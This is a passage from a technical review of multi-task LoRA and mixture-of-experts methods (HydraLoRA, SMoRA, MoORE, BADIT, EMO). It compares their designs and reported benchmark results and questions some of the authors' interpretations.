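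Tasks can also share one of an adapter's two matrices. HydraLoRA shares $A$, because the $A$ matrices of different tasks looked alike. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) tested this with adapters for classification and summarising. Their $A$ matrices were alike when both adapters started from the same random initialisation, but had little in common when the initialisations differed, even for the same task. So the similarity came mostly from the initialisation, as the small early gradients of $A$ would suggest.

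They propose sharing $B$ instead:

$$y = W_0x + B\sum_i \omega_i(x)\,A_i x$$

where $\omega_i(x)$ is again the router's weight for adapter $i$. With a shared $B$, they found fewer gradient conflicts and much larger gradients than with a shared $A$. They attribute the small gradients of a shared $A$ to conflict, but these would start small even without any. On LLaMA2-7B, sharing $B$ beat HydraLoRA by 0.68 points on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer has in common with a reference answer. The result weakens the case for HydraLoRA's particular split more than it strengthens the case for sharing in general.

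### Units smaller than an adapter

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Each Rank Could be an Expert*, divide the adapter further. They start from the observation that several adapters with a router are the same thing as one large adapter with parts that switch on and off:

$$\sum_i g_i(x)\,B_iA_ix = B\,G(x)\,A\,x$$

Here $B$ and $A$ contain all the small matrices side by side, and $G(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of the router's weights. With separate adapters, the entries of $G(x)$ switch on and off in blocks. In a comparison with the total rank fixed at 64 and the active rank at 16, smaller blocks gave better results. SMoRA therefore makes every rank (one column of $B$ with its row of $A$) a separate expert.

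They tested it on 48 language tasks with LLaMA2-7B, with eight of 64 ranks active for each token:

| Adapter | Average score |
|---|---|
| One adapter, rank 8 | 52.9 |
| Eight adapters of rank 8, one active | 55.4 |
| One adapter, rank 64 | 57.8 |
| SMoRA, 8 of 64 ranks active | 58.8 |

Again, a single larger adapter recovered most of the gain over the small one. SMoRA beats the larger adapter by one point but has more parameters, because its router must score every rank, as in the similar design of Wu, Li and colleagues. The router also takes more computation than the eight active ranks, though SMoRA's total is still about 63% of the rank-64 adapter's.

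This seems to conflict with the finding that pooling the tiny adapters of MoE experts improves them. But those adapters limited how far each expert could change. In SMoRA, by contrast, any rank can combine with any other, so a task can share some ranks with neighbouring tasks without being confined to a small block of ranks.

Yuan and colleagues take the units from the pretrained model itself. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $\sigma_d u_d v_d^{\top}$, where the $u_d$ are at right angles to each other, as are the $v_d$. Their method, MoORE, treats each piece as an expert. The router changes the strength of each piece according to the task $k$ and the input:

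$$y = \sum_d \big(\sigma_d + p_d^{\top}t_k + q_d^{\top}\Gamma x\big)\,u_d v_d^{\top}x$$

The vector $t_k$ represents the task. (Some versions also rotate the input first.) All tasks share the learned parameters $p_d$, $q_d$ and $\Gamma$, so a training step on one task can still affect the others through the router, even though the pieces are orthogonal. The router also gives weight to most of the pieces, so tasks do not end up with separate sets of pieces.

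On nine commonsense-reasoning tasks with LLaMA-3.1 8B, MoORE scored 85.1, compared with 84.3 for the best routed-adapter design and 79.5 for one ordinary adapter. After this training, its average on seven general tests was 1.3% below the original model's, a smaller loss than with any other method. When Yuan and colleagues added tasks one at a time, every method's average fell, and they attribute part of the drop to growing conflict. But they ordered the tasks by difficulty, so the average would probably have changed even without interference.

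### Basic abilities instead of tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that designers should separate the "basic abilities" that many tasks use, not the tasks themselves. In one test of how much tasks overlap, they added eight LoRA experts with a router to two language models, used the top four experts for each task, and checked which experts in the last layer each of 15 tasks used. Many experts served several tasks.

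That result was unavoidable because each task uses four of the eight experts. Two tasks can have no expert in common only if they use opposite halves, and a third task must then overlap with at least one of them. Of the 105 pairs among 15 tasks, at least 49 must share an expert. If experts were assigned at random, almost 99% of pairs would overlap. The paper's maps of neurons and weights are better evidence, since nothing in their design forces tasks to share neurons or weights, but overlap in these maps does not show that the tasks harm each other.

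Their method, BADIT, also begins with a singular value decomposition. It takes the largest rank-one pieces of a pretrained matrix, divides them into groups that serve as LoRA experts, and freezes the rest of the matrix. During training it regroups the pieces by the direction of their gradients, choosing groups that make

$$\sum_k \Big\|\sum_{i\in \text{group }k}\hat g_i\Big\|^2$$

as large as possible, where $\hat g_i$ is the gradient of piece $i$ scaled to length 1. Two pieces with the same gradient direction contribute 4 to this sum if they are in one group and 2 if they are apart, so the method puts them together. It also pushes the average directions of different groups towards right angles.

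They trained six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on the 15 tasks, either all together or one after another. These are ROUGE scores averaged over the six models:

| Method | Tasks together | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 52.8 | 45.9 |
| GainLoRA, an earlier method for separating tasks | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| Adapters with an ordinary router (LoRAMoE) | 52.8 | 46.5 |
| BADIT | 54.7 | 48.9 |

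BADIT's reported gain of 2.68 points is over GainLoRA when the tasks come one after another. With all the tasks together, the lead is about 2.1 points. In that setting, GainLoRA and the ordinary router did no better than one shared adapter, so BADIT's gain is not just the usual benefit of adding a router. BADIT took 1.22 times as long to train as the ordinary router. In tests on three of the models, removing the regrouping step hurt performance more than replacing the pretrained pieces with newly initialised adapters.

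Training each task alone is the more relevant comparison for manual assignment. Wang, Li and colleagues report how much each method's scores changed when the tasks were trained jointly instead of separately. Subtracting those changes from the joint-training scores gives about 54.0 for ordinary adapters trained on one task each. One adapter per task would therefore recover about 60% of BADIT's lead over a single shared adapter, without any new method. BADIT's remaining lead of about 0.7 points suggests that the tasks gain a little from sharing.

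BADIT's resistance to forgetting is modest. After learning the tasks in sequence, it scored almost four points lower than an ordinary adapter that learned them all together. BADIT also trains the largest pieces of the pretrained weights, which the model's other abilities use too, whereas ordinary adapters leave the base model unchanged. The name "basic abilities" is an analogy, because the method groups pieces with similar gradients, and these groups need not match anything a person would call an ability.

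### Modules that form during pre-training

The methods so far add modules to a finished model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) instead train an MoE model from scratch so that usable modules form inside it. They object to fixed domains such as *FlexOlmo*'s because the designer would have to label all the training text, and because they expect such domains to limit overall performance. *FlexOlmo* outperformed a standard MoE, which casts some doubt on the second objection.

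EMO uses document boundaries instead of labels, on the assumption that the words in one document mostly concern the same subject. For each document, it averages the router's shares over all the tokens and forms a pool from the $d$ experts with the highest averages. The router then picks each token's eight experts only from that pool. The pool size $d$ varies randomly between documents, from eight to all 127 routed experts, so that the model learns to work with subsets of any size.

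Load balancing at first worked against this. When the balancing loss covered only a few documents at a time, it spread each document's tokens over many experts, and training became unstable. Computing the loss over a much larger set of documents fixed the problem, because documents that use different experts can then balance each other. This supports Lasy and colleagues' suspicion that balancing over small batches scatters subjects across experts.

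They trained a model with 14 billion stored and one billion active parameters on a trillion tokens, along with a standard MoE of the same design. To test the modules, they kept only the experts that the router used most for one subject, such as mathematics or history, and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | EMO, loss in accuracy | Standard MoE, loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
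| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

One example of the subject was enough to choose a good subset of experts. EMO's experts also specialised in subjects, while the standard model's mostly specialised in grammar and punctuation. The mixed use of experts in ordinary MoE models therefore comes partly from how developers train them, and a simple training rule can change it.

The rule slightly lowers most scores. With all experts present, EMO scored 0.4 points above the standard model on MMLU but between 0.8 and 1.9 points below it on four other groups of tests. The rule also does not isolate subjects. Two documents with random pools of 32 experts would share about eight of them, and training on either document would change those eight. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could later extend one subset by itself, but doing so would also affect any other subject that uses the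 same experts.
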